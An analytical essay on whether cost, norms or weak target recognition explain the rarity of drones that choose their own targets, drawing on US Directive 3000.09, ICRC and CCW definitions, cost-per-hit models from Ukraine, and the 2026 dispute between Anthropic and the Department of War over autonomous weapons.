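# Cost, norms and the barrier to autonomous targeting by drones

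## Autonomous targeting and what could hold it back

Autonomous targeting means that a machine selects a target and attacks it without a human choosing that particular target. Military drones have had a narrow form of this ability for more than thirty years. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radars and dives into them. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 commentary in Just Security, treats the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. People have nevertheless continued to choose the targets of nearly all armed drones. As of September 2026, according to McAuliffe (2026) in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, machines picking their own targets did not yet dominate the battlefield.

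Three things could explain why autonomous targeting by drones was so rare. Autonomy may have cost more than it was worth. Norms, which are shared standards of acceptable conduct written in law or policy or held as professional or moral habits, may have held armed forces back. Or the machines may not have been able to tell a tank from a tractor reliably enough to be trusted.

The answer matters because these barriers would fail in different ways. If price is the barrier, it will disappear as chips get cheaper, whatever anyone would prefer. Norms can hold even when the price falls, and governments can strengthen them or let them decay. Poor recognition falls between the two. Cheap computing helps to improve it, but so do good training images and honest testing, which cheaper chips don't provide.

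### One attack, four arrangements

Suppose a crew wants to destroy an armoured vehicle parked beside a road several kilometres away.

In the simplest arrangement, a pilot steers the drone until impact. The crew launches a first-person view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap craft that the pilot flies using video from its camera and usually loses in the attack. The pilot finds the vehicle on the screen, judges it a proper target and steers into it. The drone has to keep sending video and receiving commands until the last second.

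With terminal guidance, the pilot still finds the vehicle and marks it on the screen, but software then keeps it in view and steers the drone toward it, even if the radio link drops. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, worked roughly like this. According to Just Security, operators flew most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. A person chooses the target, but may lose the chance to call off the attack if the vehicle's crew climbs out with raised hands in the last seconds.

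With autonomous target selection, a commander marks an area on the map, sets a time limit and a type of target, such as armoured vehicles, and launches the drone. The drone searches the area, compares its sensor data with a stored profile, and attacks something that matches. No human chooses the individual target, and the launching side does not need to know it is there. Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, can reportedly work this way.

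A system could go further and decide when and where to hunt. The commander would state a purpose, such as stopping supplies from reaching a town, and the system would choose the road, the hour and the number of drones, and then the vehicles to attack. No such system existed in Ukraine when the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed the front as it stood around 2024. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes partial autonomy in particular functions and AI that was too immature for more.

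The most important step for this subject is from terminal guidance to autonomous target selection. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recommend asking which functions a machine performs on its own, using the military's list of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Terminal guidance automates tracking and the last part of engagement. Autonomous target selection also automates finding and choosing the target. Lundgren and Wood judge it far less fraught for a machine to track a target that a human has already identified than to find one itself. The change in hardware can be small, because a drone that recognises vehicles to help its pilot lock on already has a good part of what it needs to select one.

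### Why definitions of "autonomous weapon" disagree

No definition of an autonomous weapon is universally accepted. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), scholars most often cite the one in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons. That definition covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive classes weapons that use terminal guidance only to hit a target the operator has selected as "semi-autonomous". In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive.

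The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, draws nearly the same line. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats a weapon as autonomous if the user cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence. Mines count, as do some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to attack) and the automatic guns that shoot down missiles. "Locking on" to a pre-defined target does not make a weapon autonomous.

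British doctrine of 2017 used a much stricter definition. It reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Probably only a system that plans its own hunt would meet that definition. A drone searching a marked area for tanks would not, so a government could field thousands of them and still truthfully renounce autonomous weapons under its own definition. Lundgren and Wood think the wording served that political purpose; Britain has since softened it. They also criticize the American and Red Cross wording as too broad, because it covers landmines, missile interceptors and AI-guided drones alike. A ministry that wants to reassure voters needs a different definition from a lawyer who wants to cover every risky machine.

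Diplomats have argued over individual words in the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. They discuss these systems under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose member states decide by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of the treaty's expert group, defines such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without human intervention in those tasks. If a human has told a drone what a tank looks like, a state might argue that the human did the identifying and that the drone therefore falls outside the definition. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* recorded that the chair restored "identify" together with a clause meant to address this concern, which says that a human setting the target's parameters does not exclude the system from the definition. The group adopted its final report, which includes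 a definition, on 4 September 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, though Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down".

Even where the wording agrees, two kinds of case remain difficult. One concerns groups of targets. Under the American directive, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if its operator selects "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but not if the operator selects a model of tank. A United Nations transcript records the CCW chair drawing the same distinction between a formation that people have picked out and a class from which the machine picks targets. Just Security tests the rule with a swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive,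 the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear under the directive whether a human has still chosen the targets.

The other awkward case is a weapon that could choose its own targets but is not used that way. Anduril, an American manufacturer, sells a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each attack. Such a drone could count as autonomous under the CCW chair's reading, which depends on what a system is capable of, although it is semi-autonomous in the way its users operate it. This kind of weapon is especially relevant to the question of what holds autonomy back, because someone has left a working ability switched off.

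Sources also use the terms differently. *Human on the loop* usually means that a person supervises a weapon and can stop it. *Warfare* (2026) equates such weapons with semi-autonomous ones, while the Pentagon classes them as autonomous. Ukraine had no legal definition at the time of CSIS's research, and soldiers there used "autonomous" for almost anything without a crew. A count of autonomous drones therefore tells us little unless we know how the writer defined the term.

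### How jamming cuts the link, and why an onboard computer helps

Jamming drowns out the radio signals that connect a drone to its pilot or to satellite navigation. The defender has the advantage because a radio signal weakens with the square of distance, and a drone nearing its target is far from its pilot and close to the defender's jammers. If the pilot's transmitter is 10 kilometres away and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres away, the noise reaches the drone about 400 times stronger than the command. Signals from navigation satellites, thousands of kilometres up, are even fainter when they arrive. Many jamming attacks cover an area instead of aiming at one aircraft, as Lundgren and Wood point out, so a single jammer can shield everything parked around it.

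An onboard computer avoids this problem by making the radio link unnecessary. It finds the marked object in each new picture from the drone's camera, works out how far the object has drifted from the centre, and corrects the course. None of this uses radio, so there is no signal to jam. CSIS estimates that the share of attacks that succeed rises from roughly 10–20 percent to roughly 70–80 percent, partly because the drones also take much less skill to pilot.

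Terminal guidance still requires a working link until the pilot has found the target and marked it. Recognition software in Ukraine had increased the distance at which a drone could lock on from 300 metres to an average of about one kilometre in combat, and two in good conditions. Where jamming reaches further than that, the picture breaks up before the pilot can mark a target, and terminal guidance is no use. A drone that finds its own target does not have this weakness. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to adopt terminal guidance and, if it gets strong enough, a reason to move on to autonomous targeting.

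A drone that can operate without a data link does not necessarily choose its own targets, but reports often blur the two abilities. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by Article 36, quotes UN experts who wrote that weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 attacked "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition" in Libya in 2020. That description would fit a drone using terminal guidance to hit a target its operator had chosen. The experts' next phrase, "fire, forget and find", points to autonomous target selection, but the manufacturer disputes that the drone was fully autonomous, and the lack of a data link does not establish whether it was.

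### What would count as evidence for each barrier

The relevant cost is the cost per hit, which is the price of one drone divided by the probability that it hits its target. If a hypothetical drone cost $500 and had a 15 percent chance of success, each hit would cost about $3,300. Adding a computer that doubled the price but raised the chance to 75 percent would reduce the cost per hit to about $1,300. If cost is the barrier, forces with very different laws and traditions should adopt autonomy at about the time it lowers their cost per hit, and none should leave a cheap and useful capability unused. In Ukraine, terminal guidance spread as modules got cheaper, which shows that price had held it back. This is much weaker evidence about autonomous target selection, because a pilot who marks the target breaks no norm under the main definitions.

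It would be evidence for norms if a force had a working autonomous mode and would gain from using it, but still kept a human in the decision. The Altius looks like a candidate, but Just Security cautions that policies of this sort often derive from technical limits. A force may sensibly keep an operator because the software still makes bad mistakes. It would also be evidence if states banned a weapon before anyone had used it widely; the ICRC cites the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers. A written rule isn't enough to show that a norm is at work. American policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains. The policy requires a rigorous senior review, which can slow a programme down even if no one involved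 thinks autonomy is wrong.

If the barrier is telling targets apart, autonomy should arrive first where targets are easy to recognize and civilians are absent, and last where soldiers and civilians mix. This fits the pattern so far. The ICRC finds that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians. But a norm would produce the same pattern, because these are also the easiest targets to attack lawfully. A better test would be whether a force starts to use autonomous target selection when recognition improves but prices and rules stay the same.

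This barrier also overlaps with the other two. A drone that dives on a decoy is wasted, which raises the cost per hit. But killing a soldier who is trying to surrender counts as a hit in that calculation, so this mistake restrains an army only if it cares about distinction, the legal duty to attack only military targets and to spare civilians and soldiers who surrender or are wounded. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violating this duty. An army indifferent to the law could therefore field drone software that a scrupulous army would reject.

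### The strong and the moderate cost thesis

People who say that cost was the real barrier to autonomous targeting may hold either a strong or a moderate thesis. The strong thesis is that norms have no effect. Armies talk about human control while autonomy is expensive or useless, and stop once autonomy is worthwhile. The moderate thesis is that norms do restrain armies, but only while breaking them gains little.

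These views differ over how much the norm affects a force's decision to adopt autonomy. Let *G* be the military gain a force expects from letting drones choose targets, *C* the extra cost, and *N* the weight it gives to the norm, including legal exposure, angry allies and its own officers' scruples, all measured on the same scale. The force adopts autonomy when *G* > *C* + *N*. Under the strong thesis, *N* is zero. Under the moderate thesis, *N* is real but limited, so a large enough gain outweighs it. People who believe norms are a lasting barrier think *N* is very large, or that some officers will not violate the norm for any gain.

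Cheaper chips reduce only *C*. Even if chips were free, a force would still compare *G* with *N*, so the moderate thesis depends less on the price of a module than on how badly a force needs what autonomy offers. Heavy jamming and a shortage of soldiers both increase that need.

A single clear case of an army refusing on principle to use a cheap, effective and useful weapon would disprove the strong thesis. The moderate thesis is harder to disprove, because its defenders can always reply afterward that the weapon must have offered too little. A fair test of it requires an estimate of the weapon's benefit that doesn't depend on whether anyone used it.

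Game theory gives the moderate thesis some support. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, analyses contests in which each side does better by abandoning restraint whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Both sides abandon restraint if the contest is played once, but restraint can survive repeated play if they care enough about the future and can detect and punish a breach. "Gains little" then means gaining little compared with what the side that breaks the norm expects to lose later, and an army that fears defeat this year will not give much weight to later losses. Detection is also a problem, because from the ground a strike by a drone that chose its own target may look exactly like one whose target a pilot marked.

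Dasdan illustrates the pressure with the war in Ukraine, where both sides rapidly built and used more drones while diplomats discussed weapons governance. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because no norm forbade building drones. McAuliffe's fear that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting decisions" is more relevant. But it makes sense only if those decisions still impose some restraint today, which contradicts the strong thesis.

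## The case that cost is the barrier

The simplest explanation for the rarity of autonomous targeting is that it was a bad buy. As an argument, the cost view runs like this:

1. Armed forces adopt equipment that lowers the cost of a hit, and leave alone equipment that raises it.
2. For years, a computer able to recognise and follow a target cost too much to put on a drone that flies only once.
3. Computing then became cheap, and jamming made drones that depended on a radio link miss more often.
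4. Therefore armies left autonomy off cheap drones while it cost more than it gained, and began to adopt it when that reversed.

Several of these premises come from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomy in weapons. He does not hold that price was the only barrier, and some of his evidence suggests it wasn't. TWZ's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* comes closer to making the whole argument. Some anti-ship missiles can already search for several types of target stored in a library and choose one using rules their users set before launch, but these missiles cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars each. Now that the hardware is small and cheap, TWZ expects that inexpensive drones "will soon be choosing their own targets en masse", and it doubts that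 treaties could slow this much.

### Precise mass and the cost exchange

Horowitz (2026), in *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*, calls the wider change "precise mass". Commercial manufacturing, better AI and the spread of precision guidance now allow almost any force to strike accurately, in large numbers and at low cost.

For decades, hitting distant targets accurately was expensive. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, give three reasons why few countries could copy the American ability to do it. A country needed satellites or aircraft to find the target, bombers or ships to launch from, and guided munitions that worked with both. Much of this equipment was extremely expensive. Using it well also took highly trained people and a doctrine built around it. By late 2024 Ukraine, with the world's 57th-largest economy, could build four million drones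 a year. Only the second of these obstacles is a matter of price. A cheap drone with a camera also reduces the need for separate systems, because it both observes and strikes the target, but somebody still has to learn to use it.

Writers on precise mass often compare what an attacker spends with what the defender spends to stop the attack, a comparison called the cost exchange. In *Are We Ready?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, Horowitz describes the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, firing "flying lawnmowers" worth $20,000 to perhaps $50,000 at American ships, which shot them down with $2 million missiles. Horowitz and Schwartz similarly argue that the Iranian-designed Shahed drones Russia sends against Ukraine are so cheap that Russia can keep launching them even if only 10 or 20 percent get through.

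Suppose an attacker sends ten $50,000 drones at a warship, and the defender stops nine of them with one $2 million missile each. The attacker has spent $500,000 to land one hit, while the defender has spent $18 million and still been hit. The defender may have been right to fire every missile, since a warship is worth far more than $2 million, but it can't do so every week for years.

Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, compares costs from the attacker's side. The price of one Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, would buy more than 130 FPV drones. If only one drone in ten succeeds, the same money buys 13 hits. This comparison favors the Javelin by assuming that it never misses, but it also favors the drones by counting a hit from a small drone as equal to a hit from a purpose-built anti-tank missile.

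None of this involves autonomous targeting yet, since a Shahed normally flies to fixed coordinates and a pilot steers the FPV drone. Armies want huge numbers of drones because of the cost exchange, but that alone doesn't explain why they would want autonomy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Pentagon's Replicator programme set out to combine masses of cheap systems with the greater autonomy they would need to survive in a more contested environment. Horowitz says in the podcast that heavy jamming makes more autonomy in weapons "an inevitability" in some ways, because the weapons won't work without it.

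Computing has also become cheaper. Davis gives the example of satellite navigation. The US Army's portable GPS set of 1980 weighed about as much as a sledgehammer and cost as much as a median-priced house in Mississippi, in today's money. A receiver now weighs less than two playing cards and costs 0.13 percent as much as the 1980 set.

Recognising a tank, though, takes a lot more computing than running a GPS receiver. Davis estimates that a drone could lift a powerful data-centre chip and a spare battery, but that its onboard power would run the chip for only about ten seconds. Developers have got around this by narrowing the task. According to Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, the Ukrainian military makes large-scale use of models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on computers about 14 times less powerful than a leading AI chip. This supports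 the premise that computing good enough for some targeting tasks has become cheap, and makes it doubtful that controls on advanced chips could keep the price up.

### When a guidance module pays

Robert Brovdi, the former grain trader who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told AFP in an interview carried by the Kyiv Post that "Numbers are the foundation of war." In March 2026 he put the cost of killing one Russian soldier at $878 in equipment alone, as Mazurenko reported in *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says* (2026). His average for the past year was about $918, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs to eliminate one Russian* (2026). TechLetters' *Scaling to autonomous war drones* gives an estimate of around $1,650 for 2024. These are one side's own figures, but they show that the head of a large drone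 force thinks in terms of cost per result, as the argument's first premise requires.

The same reasoning gives a rule for when to add a guidance module, the onboard computer that provides terminal guidance. Let *c* be the price of the drone and *p* the probability that it hits. On average it takes 1/*p* drones to score one hit, so the cost per hit is *c*/*p*. A module with price *m* raises the price of the drone to *c* + *m* and, if it works, raises the probability of a hit to *p′*. The cost per hit becomes (*c* + *m*)/*p′*. The module pays for itself when

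(*c* + *m*)/*p′* < *c*/*p*

Multiplying both sides by *p′*/*c* gives the break-even rule:

*p′*/*p* > 1 + *m*/*c*

In other words, the module has to multiply the hit rate by more than it multiplies the price.

Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost* puts an FPV drone at about $400. The other inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | Price of drone and module | Hit rate | Cost per hit |
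|---|---|---|---|
| No module | $400 | 20% | $2,000 |
| $500 module | $900 | 40% | $2,250 |
| $40 module | $440 | 40% | $1,100 |
| Heavy jamming, no module | $400 | 10% | $4,000 |
| Heavy jamming, $500 module | $900 | 40% | $2,250 |

The $500 module doubles the hit rate but more than doubles the drone's price, so a force that cares only about cost per hit would not buy it. The $40 module adds a tenth to the price and nearly halves the cost per hit. If jamming gets worse, the same $500 module quadruples the hit rate and is easily worth buying. Either cheaper modules or heavier jamming can therefore lead to adoption on its own, and both occurred in Ukraine.

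The table assumes that jamming has no effect on a drone with a module, but it would have some effect because the pilot still needs the link to find and mark the target. Even so, under heavy jamming the $500 module pays for itself as long as its drone hits more than 22.5 percent of the time. Actual gains may also be larger than the doubling assumed here. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) quotes Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, who writes of "one or two drones per target rather than eight or nine".

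A module's value is limited because a hit rate can't exceed 100 percent. With a 20 percent hit rate, perfect accuracy would multiply the $400 drone's hits by five, so a module that costs more than $1,600 could never pay for itself. A $50,000 guidance unit pays for itself on a $1 million missile if it raises the hit rate by more than a twentieth, but on the $400 drone it would have to multiply the hit rate by 126. This difference is the strongest support for the claim that autonomy was once too expensive for expendable drones. It also explains, without appealing to moral objections, why self-targeting reached costly missiles long before it reached cheap drones.

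The rule also applies to solutions that don't involve autonomy. Some crews fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Horowitz raised this option with Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* and noted that somebody might cut the cable. Suppose the cable adds $400 to the price of a drone and gives it the same 40 percent hit rate as the $500 module. Each hit then costs $2,000, which is less than with the module, even under heavy jamming. So autonomy has to cost less per hit than both the bare drone and the cheapest way of keeping the pilot connected.

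### Pilots, software and the value of the target

A miss wastes a trained pilot's time as well as a drone. Pilots are scarce, and the enemy hunts them. Ukraine awards its units points for the targets they hit, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an enemy drone pilot is now worth twice as many points as an infantryman. The Royal Australian Air Force advises organisations to prioritise skilled operators for now because full autonomy is still immature.

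Suppose each launch uses up $600 worth of crew time and risk. Without a module and without heavy jamming, the cost per hit is then $1,000 divided by 20 percent, or $5,000. With the $500 module, it is $1,500 divided by 40 percent, or $3,750, so the module is worth buying once crew time and risk are counted. A force that is short of pilots should therefore adopt autonomy earlier than it would if it counted only the price of its drones, and *c* should include everything an attempt uses up.

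Software raises the cost at first, because someone has to collect and label images, train the system, test it, make it work on different drones and teach crews to use it. If that work costs $10 million, it adds $1,000 to each drone in a force of 10,000, but only $10 to each in a force of a million. A country that already builds drones by the million can therefore afford autonomy that a country with a few thousand can't, even if both pay the same for chips. A proposal in Lawfare for an autonomous army of a million drones depends on these economies of scale. But the first challenge it lists is low-cost machine vision that is accurate enough to "reasonably identify targets", and falling prices don't improve accuracy.

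Cost per hit is a sensible measure when a crew can keep trying until it succeeds. When there is only one chance, as when a missile launcher is about to drive away, the value of the target matters too. If the target is worth *V*, the module pays for itself when (*p′* − *p*)*V* > *m*. Raising the hit rate from 20 to 40 percent with the $500 module is worthwhile for any target worth more than $2,500, which includes nearly any armoured vehicle. On this measure, even fairly expensive autonomy should have been worth buying early on for use against valuable mobile targets. The Harpy, which hunts air-defence radars, fits this pattern. But cheap drones have also hunted tanks, and on this measure price is a weaker explanation for leaving autonomy out of them.

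The value of a target also changes during a war. In the autumn of 2025, Ukrainian officials doubled the points for killing or gravely wounding a soldier, after Russian forces had pulled their vehicles back from the front and begun to rely on small groups of infantry. A module that follows vehicles well is worth less once the vehicles leave. The formula also leaves out the harm of hitting the wrong person.

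The enemy's response makes any gain hard to keep. TechLetters suggests that a high degree of autonomy might cut the cost of hitting a soldier to between $100 and $250, "but probably not for long", because the other side would stop exposing its people in the same way. Davis compares this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the runners must run as hard as they can just to stay in the same place. A module may be worth its price this year but not next year, and an army will probably still buy it because its opponent is making the same calculation.

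### What should happen if cost was the barrier

If the cost view is right, human control should last longest where the radio link is reliable. Horowitz points out in the podcast that in the war on terrorism, American operators could keep a drone circling overhead, fire a missile and watch it until impact with no chance of jamming. An onboard computer would have raised the hit rate very little. Human control of those strikes may have been a matter of convenience, even though some people took it for a principle.

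Adoption should also be reversible. If fibre-optic cable or a better radio gave pilots back a dependable link for less than the price of a module, armies should stop buying modules, even if the modules still worked and everyone was used to them.

The move from terminal guidance to autonomous target selection should follow the same cost rule. A drone with terminal guidance already hits more often, so most of the gain has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from labour. Take the drone with the $40 module, a 40 percent hit rate and $600 of crew costs, for which each hit costs $2,600. Suppose that software for choosing targets adds $100, that one person can launch ten drones in the time it took to fly one, and that the hit rate falls to 30 percent because the machine is worse than a pilot at finding targets. Crew costs fall to $60 a launch, and a hit costs $2,000. These numbers are again illustrative,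 but in this example an army following the cost rule would accept a machine that hits less often than its pilots, because the saving on labour outweighs the cost of the software and the extra misses.

Autonomy would probably also help at long range. Shaheds already fly hundreds of miles without a pilot, but only to fixed coordinates, because an ordinary radio link doesn't reach that far and a satellite link adds cost and requires a bigger drone. TWZ argues that a long-range drone able to search for its own targets could attack vehicles far behind the front. Unaided drones almost never hit moving targets at that range, so even a low hit rate would be an improvement. If cost is the barrier, autonomous target selection should spread first where pilots are scarcest or where no affordable link can reach.

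The United States is a difficult case for the premise that armies buy whatever lowers the cost of a hit. In 2024 Horowitz and Schwartz found that the Pentagon was putting an extremely small fraction of its budget into precise mass, although its ships had been firing $2 million missiles at cheap drones. According to Horowitz, the first American precise mass system was a drone reverse-engineered from the Shahed, which US forces fielded early in the 2026 war with Iran, years after Russia began using the original. He judges that the primary barrier to the Navy's adoption of such systems "is organizational", because the Navy prefers large ships and familiar ways of buying them. A defender of the cost view can answer that a rich country at peace may feel little pressure to economise, but a service that passes over cheaper weapons out of habit is still held back by something other than cost.

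### Adoption and permission

A common objection is that price can explain when an army adopts a weapon but not whether it is allowed to, because a cheap weapon can still be forbidden.

Defenders of the cost view can reply that lack of permission was not the barrier, at least in the United States. The Pentagon directive bans no autonomous weapon, and Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that its senior review does not cover weapons that defend ships and bases, or research and prototypes. Horowitz also told Schneider that about 40 militaries had deployed autonomous weapons of some kind since the early 1980s, many of them automatic guns and similar systems. The United States has had its directive since 2012, but for most of the time since then it did not field cheap drones that chose their own targets. High costs could explain this, but so could poor performance.

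Supporters of the cost view can also accept part of the objection. Horowitz stresses that commanders must obey the law on the use of force whether they use a bow and arrow or an autonomous weapon. Cheaper chips don't change that duty. The break-even rule is a claim about what armies do, so it doesn't make any attack lawful.

But what armies do depends partly on what they think they are allowed to do, and Horowitz's own account counts against the strong thesis that norms have no effect. He reports that many people in the Pentagon wrongly believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited, and that this and similar myths hold back adoption because officials fear bureaucratic constraints. A real prohibition could presumably slow adoption too, if an imagined one could do so in the best-funded military in the world.

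The strong thesis can be tested only if cost means money, equipment and labour. If legal reviews, offended allies and uneasy officers also counted, anything that stopped an army would be a cost by definition, and the thesis could not turn out false. Defined narrowly, cost is a good explanation of why autonomy came late to cheap drones, but it doesn't show how much restraint there was in the meantime. It is easy to keep a norm against a weapon that nobody can afford, so the years before cheap modules are poor evidence of whether the norm was weak or strong.

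## The case that norms are the barrier

A norm can keep a cheap and useful weapon out of a war only if someone who could approve it, buy it, build it or order its use declines to. Suppose a brigade has a drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself, at a lower cost per hit than the piloted version. On the cost view, the brigade launches it. On the norms view, the drone may go unused because a lawyer has not cleared it, standing orders forbid autonomous attacks, or the manufacturer refused to deliver the software. The norm restrains these people whether they think it wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill or only fear a court or an angry ally.

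### Lawyers, orders, liability and allies

Legal review comes before a weapon reaches the troops. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its member states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. For a drone that chooses targets, reviewers have to ask whether, and in what surroundings, troops can use it against military targets without endangering everyone nearby. They may reject the drone, or approve it only for places without civilians. But each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and an update can change the software after the review.

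Rules of engagement, the orders on when and against what troops may use force, limit the use of weapons already in service. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (Bode and Huelss, 2022) points out that Aegis, an American air-defence system, has four modes. In the most restrictive, a person controls each decision to use lethal force. In the least restrictive, the system operates as if its crew were incapacitated and defends itself. All four modes come with the system, so price can't explain why a captain chooses one over another. However, a commander who is losing can loosen the orders overnight.

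Personal liability gives officers their own reason for caution. Commanders are responsible for the attacks they order and can also be liable for failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but a drone is not a subordinate in the usual sense. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether a commander would bear responsibility if the swarm sent after the scattered tank formation broke the law. This uncertainty may lead careful officers to keep a pilot in charge, but it may also make autonomous drones more attractive to careless ones.

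Allies matter most to a force that depends on them for bases, weapons or intelligence. In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the American senator Gallego (2026) warned that rushed changes to the rules on autonomy would endanger allies and partners as well as American troops. An ally that considers a strike unlawful can close its airspace or stop deliveries, and cheaper chips don't reduce that penalty. The penalty deters Russia much less, because the countries most likely to object have already imposed sanctions.

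### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Procurement policy can stop a weapon before anyone builds it, since a company has little reason to finish something its main customer may not be allowed to buy. The best-documented example is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A commander who sets the area, the time limit and the type of target has exercised some judgment, even if the drone then picks the individual tank.

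Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the area and time its commander intended, and will break off or ask an operator for input if it can't. They also check the plans for realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. Both approvals require a legal review. If the software, the intended targets or the surroundings later change substantially, the process starts again.

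| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance, attacking a vehicle its operator selected | No |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | No |
| Supervised gun that picks out people approaching a base | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | Yes |
| Drone intended for use both with and without an operator choosing targets | Yes |

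A gun that fires at objects and one that fires at people might cost the same and run similar software. The directive treats them differently because of what they fire at, and price doesn't easily explain that distinction.

A drone like Anduril's Altius can avoid the review if the Pentagon intends to use it only with an operator choosing the targets. Commanders then need specific approval to use it any other way. For such a drone, the directive restricts the use of a capability that already exists.

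Even so, the directive forbids no type of autonomous weapon, including those aimed at people, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits on development, Breaking Defense reported. Outsiders also don't know how often reviewers have refused a weapon. The Pentagon would not discuss its reviews in 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still calls it "largely unforthcoming". Just Security says the natural reading of the policy is that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and it knows of no report to the contrary. That would be true whether reviewers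 had turned down many weapons or nobody had submitted one.

The rules are now changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available.

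Congress may make part of the policy harder to undo. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also require that people can supervise these weapons, stop them and take manual control, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. Those records would make a commander's liability easier to prove. The supervision requirement could matter even more, because nobody can supervise a drone that has lost its radio link to jamming, and jamming is a main reason for wanting autonomy. Yet the same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

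Reviews also need staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Congress's auditors found the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The administration has also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, though the Senate draft would give that office more to do. Understaffing could slow reviews and delay weapons, or it could make reviews superficial and let weapons through.

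### When a supplier refuses

Engineers and suppliers can refuse work that government policy allows. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) went much further.

Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the military already used Claude widely for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Department of War now insisted on "any lawful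 use". By his account, it threatened to drop Anthropic, label the company a "supply chain risk", and force it to remove the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede".

The department carried out its threat to apply the label in a letter that arrived on 4 March. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) announced a court challenge. He wrote that the label plainly applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. By June a federal judge had temporarily blocked the label, according to Hoodline's *Trump fast tracks military AI, vows it will not trample rights* (2026), which cites CBS News.

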